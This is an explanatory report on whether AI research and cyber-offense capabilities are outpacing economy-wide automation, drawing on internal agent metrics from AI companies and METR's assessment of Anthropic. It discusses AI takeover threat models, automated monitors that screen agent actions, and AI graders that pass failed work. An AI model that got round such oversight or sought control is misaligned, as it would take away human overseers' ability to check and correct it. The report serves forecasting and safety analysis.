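# Indicators of Whether AI Research and Cyber Capabilities Are Outpacing Economy-Wide Automation

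## The two orderings and what would distinguish them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is getting better at many kinds of paid work, at different speeds, and researchers disagree about which kinds it will take over first. Some expect AI systems to run AI research and break into computer networks well before they can do most other jobs. Others expect large waves of automation in offices, shops and call centers while human scientists still lead AI research. A third group thinks both sets of abilities come from the same general advances and will arrive at about the same time. The relevant measurements come from tests of AI models, AI companies' records of how their own staff work, and ordinary labor statistics.

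"AI research" here includes much engineering, which is why the literature usually refers to AI research and development (R&D). *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, defines AI R&D as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. This work ranges from collecting data and fixing bugs to choosing which hypotheses deserve computing time. Under the report's definitions, automation is any use of AI that speeds up the work, and full automation means that AI systems drive the whole process.

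A post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the arrival of advanced AI, divides that wide range by considering what would happen if all the humans left a sector. In farming, output would drop to zero, however good the tractors. A sector reaches "adequacy" when the machines could barely keep it running alone. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would slow the work more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left, as in chess. The post puts AI research close to adequacy already, with parity perhaps a couple of years after that. People probably won't notice when AI research reaches adequacy, since no company would hand its research to a system that can barely do it.

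Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find weaknesses in software, build working attacks on them and move through someone else's network without permission. Economy-wide automation means AI doing a large share of the paid tasks in most occupations, from bookkeeping to nursing.

The order matters because it determines what the world looks like when the most dangerous AI systems arrive. People who study AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, worry especially about systems that can build their own successors and break into other people's computers. *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, an essay from the research organization Forethought, calls the scenario where these abilities come first a "silent intelligence explosion", in which extremely advanced agents arrive while governments and institutions have hardly changed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026),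 in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, add that checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think the others, and that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. If ordinary jobs are automated first, people have time to learn by trial and error how to live with capable AI agents, and AI becomes a large political issue before the worst dangers exist. But people may also lose work and bargaining power while small groups make the key decisions out of sight. That is closer to the concern of people who study gradual loss of human influence, in which the economy and the state slowly stop needing most people without anyone staging a takeover.

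### Three hypotheses

The research-and-cyber-first hypothesis is that AI will be able to do most AI research and offensive cyber work well before it can do most other paid work. The broad-automation-first hypothesis is that AI will be able to do most paid work across the economy before it can run AI research or major cyberattacks on its own. The arrival-together hypothesis is that the same general advances will bring both sets of abilities at about the same time.

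These claims are about the order of events, not how soon they happen. None of them requires an intelligence explosion, the runaway process in which AI-built AI compresses years of progress into months. Much of the published argument is about the explosion, so picking out the parts that bear on order takes some care.

### The case for an early lead in research

Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as well as academics, think AI may well automate AI research before most other work. Researchers do the job almost entirely on computers, and it has many clear measures of success, so an AI agent can try a change, check the result and try again. A company that automates the work gains an edge over its rivals. It also has better data than anyone else on how the work is done, because its employees produce that data every day, and those employees know enough to judge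 the AI's output.

Other considerations support the same ordering. Top AI researchers earn very large salaries, so an artificial one could pay for itself even if it were expensive to run. Researchers can also tolerate frequent failure, because a laboratory can keep the one idea in fifty that works, whereas a surgeon who fails even one time in fifty has a serious problem. Finally, nobody needs a license to train a language model, while many other fields require a qualified human for particular tasks.

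*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, a 2025 essay, takes the point about incentives further. It argues that every serious AI company is trying to automate its own work and has little reason yet to automate other jobs, except to raise money. It therefore expects AI researchers to see fairly steady automation, while teachers and novelists see much less at first and then a great deal at once, when the companies have finished with research and turn to other jobs. The essay anticipates a year or two in which public models perform far below their potential on work unrelated to AI research.

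Offensive cyber work has some of the same features, though it is less central to these arguments. It happens on computers, and an attack that gains access has clearly succeeded. Chan and colleagues name cyber and mathematics as domains where AI could become superhuman long before it does so generally. But an AI company has every reason to automate its own research and good reasons to withhold a hacking tool, so the two abilities that the hypothesis groups together could diverge.

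### Epoch AI's opposing case

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue the other side in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. US labor productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 percentage points of this to privately funded research. Erdil and Barnett attribute roughly the same amount to public research, which has a smaller budget but probably larger spillovers. Research of all kinds then explains about 0.4 points, or some 20% of the growth. About half of the growth came from capital deepening, which means more equipment per worker, and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of know-how.

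Erdil and Barnett make a similar argument from spending. The US economy spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor, so they reason that anyone who wants the most economic value from AI should aim it at ordinary work. Firms also capture only part of the benefit of their own research, which weakens their incentive to use AI for it. Erdil and Barnett grant that a technology able to automate all research, and used for nothing else, would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they dispute that this would be its most valuable use.

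A separate argument concerns the skills that research requires. Erdil and Barnett took 14 tasks of medical scientists from a US occupational survey and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for 6 of them, and for only one of the five most important. The others call for handling samples, operating equipment, coordinating with people or keeping a long project on course. They then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, label the tasks of 12 research occupations, and it labeled much of the work as needing physical presence or complex computer use. An AI that could do all of this could already do many jobs that are more routine, so they expect "highly disruptive waves of automation" in the labor market before AI has any explosive effect on science.

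Erdil and Barnett also doubt that automated AI research would keep accelerating itself for long, because researchers need experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and one estimate for labor and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. If ideas and experiments in AI research had the same elasticity, they calculate, a purely software-driven acceleration would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. They concede that nobody has a good estimate for AI research.

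The argument about chips is the least relevant to the order of automation, because it concerns how fast AI improves after AI has taken over the research. The growth accounting is only slightly more relevant. It shows where most of the economic value lies, but a company may well start with an activity of small total value if that activity is easier to automate or matters more to the company. The point about uncaptured benefits is especially weak for AI companies, because a firm that finds a better training method uses it in its own next model. Strategic importance also differs from economic value, so a government that fears a rival may care more about automated chip design or cyber operations than about cheaper payroll processing.

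The skills argument bears on order, but its force depends on which researchers are meant. Unlike medical scientists, AI researchers don't handle toxic materials or tissue samples, but they still have to carry out long projects, coordinate with colleagues and use ordinary software competently, which is not trivial. Toner and colleagues list long tasks, "messy" tasks with vague specifications, and learning new facts and skills on the fly as likely prerequisites for both highly automated AI research and large effects on the wider world. If those are the real obstacles, the argument supports the two arriving together better than it supports broad automation arriving first, because the same missing skills would be holding back both.

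### Whether research skill carries over

The two orderings, research and cyber first or everything together, differ mainly in whether an AI that becomes good at AI research then quickly becomes good at everything else. The workshop participants split on this. Some found it self-evident that such a system would have broad abilities, while others thought companies would need to gather data, at some cost, in each new field. Toner and colleagues trace the disagreement to how much data a system needs to learn an unfamiliar task, and to how much even the best experts must rely on trial and error, where each experiment has to wait for the last. The forecast in Planned Obsolescence assumes that the data problem largely goes away because systems produced by fully automated research would learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data. Automating mining or chipmaking would then mainly require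 deploying AI and building enough robots.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this will not happen quickly. He writes that models get good at what they can practice, and most jobs give them nothing to practice on. The internet is full of code, which is the actual work of programming, but for most other occupations it holds only writing about the work. Training on that is like teaching a chess program from match commentary instead of games. Automated researchers could not easily simulate the missing practice, because they would have no way to tell whether success in the simulation was real. Even in software, Reed notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used coding test. Other abilities would have to wait until businesses across the economy deploy AI and share what it learns there.

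Reed offers this as a reason to expect no sudden superintelligence. It is also one of the better arguments that research and cyber capabilities will come before economy-wide automation, since it implies a long period in which AI does AI research well and most other work badly.

### What each hypothesis predicts

If research and cyber capabilities come first, the early signs appear inside a handful of AI companies. Staff hand over larger pieces of research to AI and spend more of their time checking results, and AI progress keeps its pace or speeds up without matching growth in headcount. Models break into realistic test networks unaided. Scores on legal, clerical or financial work improve more slowly, so the gap between domains widens from one model to the next, and payrolls in most occupations barely change. Companies may keep their best models to themselves for longer, if using them in-house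 is worth more than selling access.

If broad automation comes first, most of the expected signs would be publicly visible. AI would reach expert level on tests of ordinary paid work while still stalling on long research projects. Job losses would spread through many occupations and workers' share of national income would fall, while AI progress still depended on buying more chips and on human researchers deciding how to use them.

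If the abilities arrive together, each new model should improve by comparable amounts on research, hacking and office work, including on kinds of task its developers never trained it for. Deployment would still be uneven, because AI companies can use a new model before they release it, while most other employers will take much longer to adopt it. Employment figures would therefore look the same for a while whether the abilities had arrived together or research had come first.

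### What makes an indicator useful

A reader has to know whether an indicator measures capability, which is what AI systems can do in tests, or deployment, which is what organizations actually use them for. As Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, "Automatability does not imply automation." Because of regulation or slow adoption, companies could keep employing researchers even after AI can match them at equal cost.

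If the number of clerks, for example, falls because employers have given their work to AI, that shows deployment and some capability. If the number does not fall, very little follows about capability, because employers may be slow or a regulator may stand in the way. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay on how to tell whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near, argues that barriers to adoption in general need not mean slow progress, so long as they do not obstruct AI development itself. But it adds that where the barrier is inertia, AI may still be too inflexible to fit into a workplace the way a new hire would, so slow adoption is then some evidence, though weak, of limited capability.

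An indicator also needs a known lead or lag. Leading indicators move before the change of interest and lagging indicators move after it. Toner and colleagues class benchmarks, the standardized tests of AI models, as leading, because a system has to be able to do a task before anyone adopts it for that task. They class information about use inside AI companies as lagging. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, and would track actual use through staff surveys and records of how researchers spend their time. But the length of the lead is rarely known, and a test score that precedes workplace use by an unknown number of years gives little warning. Hiring figures can also mislead, since a company might sideline its researchers well before it changes whom it hires. Choosing research directions will probably be the last part of the job to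 be automated. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for it in January 2026, so evidence about it may come only shortly before full automation. Their partial workaround is to measure how long AI takes to progress from coding to running experiments to proposing them, and to extrapolate from that.

Finally, a reading has to be more likely under one ordering than another to help distinguish them. All three hypotheses predict better coding scores, so a new record on a coding test is almost no evidence about order. Heavy job losses among clerks while AI research still runs on human labor would be substantial evidence.

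People with settled views can explain away nearly any result after the fact. Toner and colleagues give the example of models that struggle with a mouse and keyboard, which someone who expects slow progress can blame on limited intelligence and someone who expects fast progress can blame on poor software tools that a company will soon fix. It therefore helps to write down beforehand what each hypothesis predicts. To test whether skills carry over, one could choose tasks far from software that the developer did not train for, and check whether each new model's gains on them keep pace with its gains on research tasks. If they do, that favors arrival together. A widening gap favors research-and-cyber first, and is much stronger evidence if the developer has been trying hard to close it.

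## How much research work AI companies hand to AI

If AI takes over AI research before most other work, the change will begin inside a few companies, and outsiders will know only what those companies choose to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic published a good deal in the second half of 2026, mostly about their use of agents, which are language models that work through a task by themselves, running commands and reading the results. Nearly every figure they published rose steeply over the year, but the figures measure different things, and some are only loosely related to how much research gets done.

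### From an idea to a trained model

A new model begins with ideas for improving the last one, such as a change to the training method or a new kind of data. Researchers usually have more ideas than they have computing time to test, so they first decide which to try. They design an experiment, write and debug its code, assemble the data and start a small training run, which somebody has to watch because runs crash. Then they interpret the results. The few changes that still help at larger scale go into the main training run, which produces the model. Engineers also write the inference code that serves the finished model to users. OpenAI points out in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop.

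Toner and colleagues divide this work between two jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and allocate computing time. Research engineers write the code, monitor the runs, fix bugs and build datasets and simulation environments. Epoch AI divides the work into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate), which OpenAI uses to sort what its researchers ask agents to do.

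The published measures cover this chain unevenly, and almost nobody measures the decide phase well. Figures for the share of code that AI writes cover only the build phase. OpenAI's success rates cover the tasks researchers give to coding agents, which are mostly building but include a growing amount of monitoring and technical help. Anthropic built its index to cover all of its AI research and development.

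### Use, success and effect

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes metrics a company can use to track how much its staff use AI, how often the AI succeeds, and how much faster research goes as a result.

Proposed measures of how much AI companies use AI in research include how researchers divide their time, how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and which actions agents have permission to take. Other proposed measures are research headcount, how a company divides its computing power, and the capital share of research spending, which is the part spent on computing and equipment instead of staff. If AI were replacing researchers, the capital share should rise, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive or a company simply bought more of them.

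They suggest measuring success by testing AI on research tasks and by looking back through AI-made work for defects that human reviewers missed. To measure effect, they suggest surveys in which staff estimate their own productivity gains and randomized trials that compare human and AI performance.

The most direct measures take the most effort to collect. Chan and colleagues say that companies can report headcount, compute and capital share relatively easily, but that randomized trials take significantly more effort. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own data, saying that the amount of code is easy to count but hard to interpret, while success on real tasks is more meaningful but complex to validate. Chan and colleagues therefore want several metrics read together. If AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, that would be a much stronger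 warning than either change alone.

Toner and colleagues sort their indicators by source of evidence into measures of broad AI capability, benchmarks specific to AI research, and signs of progress inside companies. Benchmarks measure success only on tasks that a test designer picked. Toner and colleagues write that for evidence about real work, the public depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", and the transparency laws passed so far do not focus on these indicators.

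### Running time and spending

OpenAI has published the most detailed record of AI use in research. It measures use in agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of an agent running. Until June 2026, the agents in its research organization ran for fewer total hours than the humans worked. By mid-August, the organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. The November update, also titled *Research acceleration*, showed a further rise. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) puts October use at 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times the level in May.

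OpenAI divided the August figure by days of human work and the October figure by calendar days, so the two are not directly comparable. For someone who works five days a week, 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day equals about eight per day worked, so growth since August is probably larger than a direct comparison would show.

The dollar value of OpenAI researchers' agent use has also risen. At the list prices that outside customers pay, the median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from more than $7,000 to $11,000 and then $23,000. Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, derives the doubling rate in its title from trend lines fitted to this series. List prices differ from OpenAI's own costs, and the dollar value can rise because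 researchers switch to a more expensive model, even if they give it no more work.

Running time is a poor measure of output. An agent that spends eight hours failing to fix a bug adds a full agent-workday, 24 times as much as a better model that fixes it in twenty minutes. Running an agent takes almost none of the researcher's attention, so people will start agents on jobs they would never have given to a colleague. Press coverage can blur this distinction. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reported that "output for the typical research employee" had risen 124-fold since December. That figure measures what the agents generated, and OpenAI does not claim anything close to a 124-fold gain in research.

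OpenAI also surveyed research staff, 101 of them according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If the headcount answer means that six people with agents would get as much done as ten without them, each of the six would be doing about 1.7 times as much as before. That would be a large gain for a tool most of the staff barely used in January, but much less than 5.7 agent-workdays per person might suggest. In another OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer equipped with a 2024 model.

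Nobody had to lose a colleague in these hypothetical trades, and the respondents work for a company that sells the product. But they use the agents all day and know what their colleagues contribute, so their answers are more informative than an outsider's guess.

### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI's success rates come from real requests by its researchers. In the September report, an agentic AI classifier judged whether each request had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the requests by the estimated time a human would need. It left out cases where the classifier could not determine the outcome, and any chart point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" covers everyone in the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

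The September series covers January to July and counts a task as successful even if a human stepped in. A human stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November report covers tasks that agents complete on their own. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

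The rates in the table vary widely around the average. They come from the November report, some through TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian-language article that gave the survey's size. Communication, analysis and infrastructure are broad categories, while the other rows are more specific tasks.

| Kind of work | Estimated success of OpenAI's agents |
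|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

Agents have a low success rate at creating environments, even though AI companies are keen to automate this work. An environment is a simulated setting in which a model practices a skill, and better environments should lead to better models. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, an employee of an AI company said he was using internal tools to generate around a thousand environments, far more than he could have made himself. That was a year before OpenAI's agents were succeeding 29% of the time. Both can be true, because a researcher who keeps only the good results can get a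 lot of use from a tool that usually fails.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were finishing, without help, about a third of tasks worth a day or less. The announcement can still be accurate if the system may need plenty of direction and does not have to complete the longer tasks reliably, but that is a weaker claim than many people will have heard.

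An AI grader introduces errors of its own. If agents truly succeed at a share *t* of tasks, and the grader passes a share *a* of the failures and fails a share *b* of the successes, the measured rate is *t*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *t*)*a*. With a true rate of 30%, a grader that passes 20% of failures and fails 10% of successes would give a measured rate of 41%. If *a* and *b* stay constant, the measured rate moves in the same direction as the true rate, but by somewhat less. The problem is worse if *a* grows because newer models' failures look more like successes. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's researchers complain of something similar, that work which appears complete can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction.

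Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably matters too, because the tasks left out are likely to be the ones most like research. A broken training script is easy to identify, but whether an agent's proposal for a new experiment was any good may not be clear for weeks, if ever. Some failures, though, are not the model's fault. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adjusts OpenAI's figures upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, and still gets time horizons far below those from standard benchmarks.

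### Researchers choose what to hand over

The largest problem with the success rates is that researchers don't assign tasks to agents at random. OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from changes in what its researchers delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of monitoring tasks and 20% of coding tasks. If monitoring grows from a tenth of delegated tasks to half, the overall success rate rises from 25% to 45%, even if the agents don't improve at either kind of task. This increase is almost as large as the one OpenAI reports.

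Something like this happened to a degree. Between January and August the agents' work grew in every category, and OpenAI reported especially notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs, the two kinds of work at the top of the table. But a shift as large as the one in the example looks unlikely, since code was still by far the largest use in August. That comparison is based on tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Code uses a lot of them, so the mix of tasks may have changed more than the mix of tokens.

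The bias can also make the agents' improvement look smaller than it is. OpenAI finds that researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. If researchers come to trust the agents enough to hand over harder two-hour jobs too, the success rate for two-hour jobs can fall even as the agents get better. The agents probably improved a good deal between March and October, but the evidence for an exact doubling is weak.

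The success rate excludes tasks that researchers keep for themselves. If they delegate half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, a 46% success rate means agents complete 23% of all such tasks. OpenAI could reduce the problem with data it already has by reporting the success rate for a fixed mix of categories. It could also rerun an unchanged set of past requests on each new model. A trial that randomly assigned tasks to agents or people would be better still.

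Some evidence comes from tasks that the companies did not choose. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports an experiment in which a team centered at Princeton gave frontier agents the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of credits and computing power. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and "unambiguously rejected" both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. They left more than half of the budget for model use unspent and mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats.

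Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question, as the experimenters acknowledge. Still, the experiment gave agents a week to work on a question with no obvious test of success, a kind of work that OpenAI's figures mostly leave out. The agents were weak in judgment and in changing course, which matches what OpenAI's researchers report about their own agents.

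### Anthropic's index

Anthropic measures the same shift by how much control AI has over the work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the company's prototype R&D Automation Index, alongside measures of how well it oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power. The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI. At AL0 AI has no part in the work. At AL3 it collaborates, and can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At AL5 it would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution with no human involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the measurement from internal records such as messages in Slack, its workplace chat system.

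By this measure, Claude, Anthropic's model, led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months could reflect a gradual underlying change, because the share of work above a threshold can grow quickly when a lot of work is just below it. If much of the work in February was just below the line between close direction and supervision, a modest improvement would have moved much of it over the line at once. The index could stall later for the same reason, when the remaining work is far from the line. Monthly shares for every level would help distinguish a steady rise through the scale from a sudden jump.

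The index also depends on how Anthropic weights the work. A simple count of tasks would treat choosing the direction of a research program the same as tidying a script. Anthropic acknowledges, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. A model that rates work from Slack messages relies on how people describe it, so the index may rise simply because engineers start to write "Claude did this" instead of "I did this with Claude".

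AL4 also depends heavily on what "supervises" means. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and it blocked about one in 47,000 that month. A slower system reviews transcripts afterwards and sends about 50 cases a week to humans. Both are safety checks. The researcher who requested a piece of work may also read it closely, but with so many agents running, it is unclear how much of the supervision consists only of looking at the final result.

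Outsiders have had limited ways to check any of this. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal evidence in October, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Readers also can't compare Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI uses Epoch AI's list of kinds of work and Anthropic uses Epoch AI's scale of automation, so their results share no unit. According to gentic.news, a secondary source, Anthropic put Claude's success rate on its "hardest open-ended tasks" at 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points. OpenAI's agents had a 35% success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks five months later. Anthropic might be far ahead, but the gap could also come from different tasks and a different standard of success.

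### Shares of code written by AI

The share of code that AI writes is probably the most quoted figure. Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet, Google's parent company, as putting it at 50% of new code at Google. For Anthropic, two outlets reported different shares from the same June essay, the company's *When AI builds itself*. The Next Web titled its report *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder's headline put the share at over 90%. The disagreement suggests that people handle the number loosely. A company can count lines or whole changes, and it can include everything a model generates or only what engineers merge into the main codebase. It also has to decide whom to credit for code that a model drafted and a person rewrote.

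Even a perfectly defined share would show little about research speed. In an October 2025 post, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argued that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of code of very low value. Scripts that nobody would have written by hand raise the AI share without replacing any human work. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog makes the same objection to every measure of the "fraction of work done by AIs", including by implication Anthropic's index, because AI changes which work a company does and the fraction therefore describes a different body of work each time.

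Amdahl's law also limits how much AI coding tools can speed up research. If writing code takes a share *p* of a researcher's time, and AI makes that part *s* times faster, the whole job goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. For someone who spends 30% of the day writing code, even instant code makes the whole job only 1.4 times faster, because the other 70% takes as long as before. Anthropic says it has already reached this limit and that human code review is now its bottleneck. When review is the bottleneck, raising the share of AI-written code from 80% to 95% could change very little, whereas reducing review time per change would help a lot. Few companies publish their review time per change.

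### Who has the ideas

High-level planning was a very small share of what OpenAI's agents wrote in August. This is weak evidence that AI isn't setting the research agenda, because a decision to abandon a line of research takes one sentence, while the code for a single experiment may take thousands of lines.

OpenAI's interviews are more useful. The company asked researchers where the core ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) said that people came up with every core idea and models helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said that the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a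 change. For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited every idea to people.

This evidence comes from a handful of people recalling how they came to think of something, which people do poorly. But it includes the phase of research that the quantitative measures don't cover, and it shows a difference between the two models. Most interviewees still believed that humans were better at choosing what to try, though one had "no confidence" that this would last long.

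Anthropic has tested a narrower version of the same skill. According to gentic.news, the company looked at research sessions and compared the next step a human chose with the one its best model proposed. The model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Picking the next step within a project is easier than picking the project, and the result depends on how Anthropic decided which step was better. Still, repeating this test on each new model would give earlier warning than tracking headcount or spending, because it concerns the skill most likely to keep humans in charge.

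### Research compared with other work

These figures mostly describe research alone, so none of them is enough to show that research is ahead of the rest of the economy. One comparison comes from OpenAI, where agent use grew faster in the research organization than in other teams. All of these teams have early access to the best models and an employer with strong reasons to adopt AI, so they face fewer of the usual obstacles to adoption. The gap is therefore some evidence that current agents suit research better than other office work. Part of it may reflect the type of tool measured, because OpenAI counted coding agents and researchers write more code than accountants do.

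The table of success rates, however, suggests the opposite. OpenAI's agents did best at watching runs, answering questions and communicating, which resemble work in many other offices, and worst at building the specialized software that AI research depends on. If that pattern holds when the tasks are equally long and the requests equally clear, the parts of an AI researcher's job that agents can already do are the less distinctive ones, and agents that do them well should be useful to many other employers. That would suggest that research and cyber capabilities will arrive together with broader automation rather than ahead of it. OpenAI could test this directly by publishing success rates from the same classifier for its finance, legal and support staff.

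## Whether AI is speeding up AI development

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic hand a lot of work to agents, and the agents finish more of it each month. This alone doesn't show that AI is improving faster. A researcher may do twice as much work while the company's research moves only a little faster, because everyone is waiting for the same chips. The company may also find better training methods twice as fast without its models improving twice as fast, because much of each model's improvement comes from more computing power.

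The claim that AI is speeding up AI research can refer to uplift, research speed or capability growth. Uplift is how much faster or better a person works with AI than without it, research speed is how quickly a whole company finds improvements, and capability growth is how quickly its models get better. Uplift is normally the largest of these numbers and capability growth the smallest, so a company can truthfully report a very large uplift and a modest change in the pace of progress.

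The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, so researchers can measure capability growth as the number of points the best models gain per year. Anthropic keeps its own version, AECI, which includes internal benchmarks and unreleased models. AECI scores are therefore not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public scores, but the two indexes' growth rates can be compared.

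### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence is the assessment that METR published on November 5, 2026. From August 12 to October 29, its staff reviewed Anthropic's internal records and interviewed about 15 employees to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much of any change came from AI. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements of progress in pretraining and reinforcement learning (a later stage, in which a model practices tasks and training reinforces what worked), and its own forecasts. They also saw figures on headcount, training compute and spending on agents. They did not ask to try the unreleased models (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast,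 Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

Anthropic's AECI benchmark scores have grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

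The range of 1.3 to 3 is the team's judgment about the real pace after weighing everything they saw, though thezvi labels it a confidence interval in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 applies only to the AECI calculation.

The team's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but they call this very uncertain and think other factors probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. They also found that AI mostly assists researchers and cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though staff described "signs of life". So even if the doubling is real, AI is not yet doing most AI research, which is what the research-and-cyber-first hypothesis is about.

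Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the key evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details are commercially sensitive and could show rival companies how to go faster, but he accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check.

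The redactions weaken the estimate of AI's share more than the estimate of the pace. Readers can see the AECI result, its interval and how it changes under other assumptions, but very little of the reasoning behind the 80%, the most important number for judging whether AI is causing the acceleration.

Bot Mutiny lists some other reasons for caution, all of which the evaluators disclosed. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The evaluators took no payment, but they used free tokens from Anthropic and depend on AI companies for future access. None of this suggests that they would exaggerate the acceleration in particular. It is also somewhat reassuring that, according to thezvi, the team had not expected to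 find much acceleration. thezvi adds that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### How firm the 1.9 is

Brinsa explains that the confidence interval reflects uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include. The estimate ranges from 1.1, a barely noticeable acceleration, to 2.9 depending on how the difficulty of test questions is assumed to be distributed, and most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

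The estimate also depends on when the acceleration is assumed to have started. Anthropic ran into this problem in the spring, when it analyzed Mythos Preview, a model that scored far above its predecessors. If the acceleration began with the release of Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9 times. If it began with the next model, Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, more than four times. So few models came after the assumed starting point that a single strong one largely determined the result.

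The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Their scores make a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. They also raise the estimated acceleration above the 1.7 times that Anthropic had reported in the system card for Haiku 5.5 (the technical document published with the model). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the evaluators attribute their higher figure to including the newer models.

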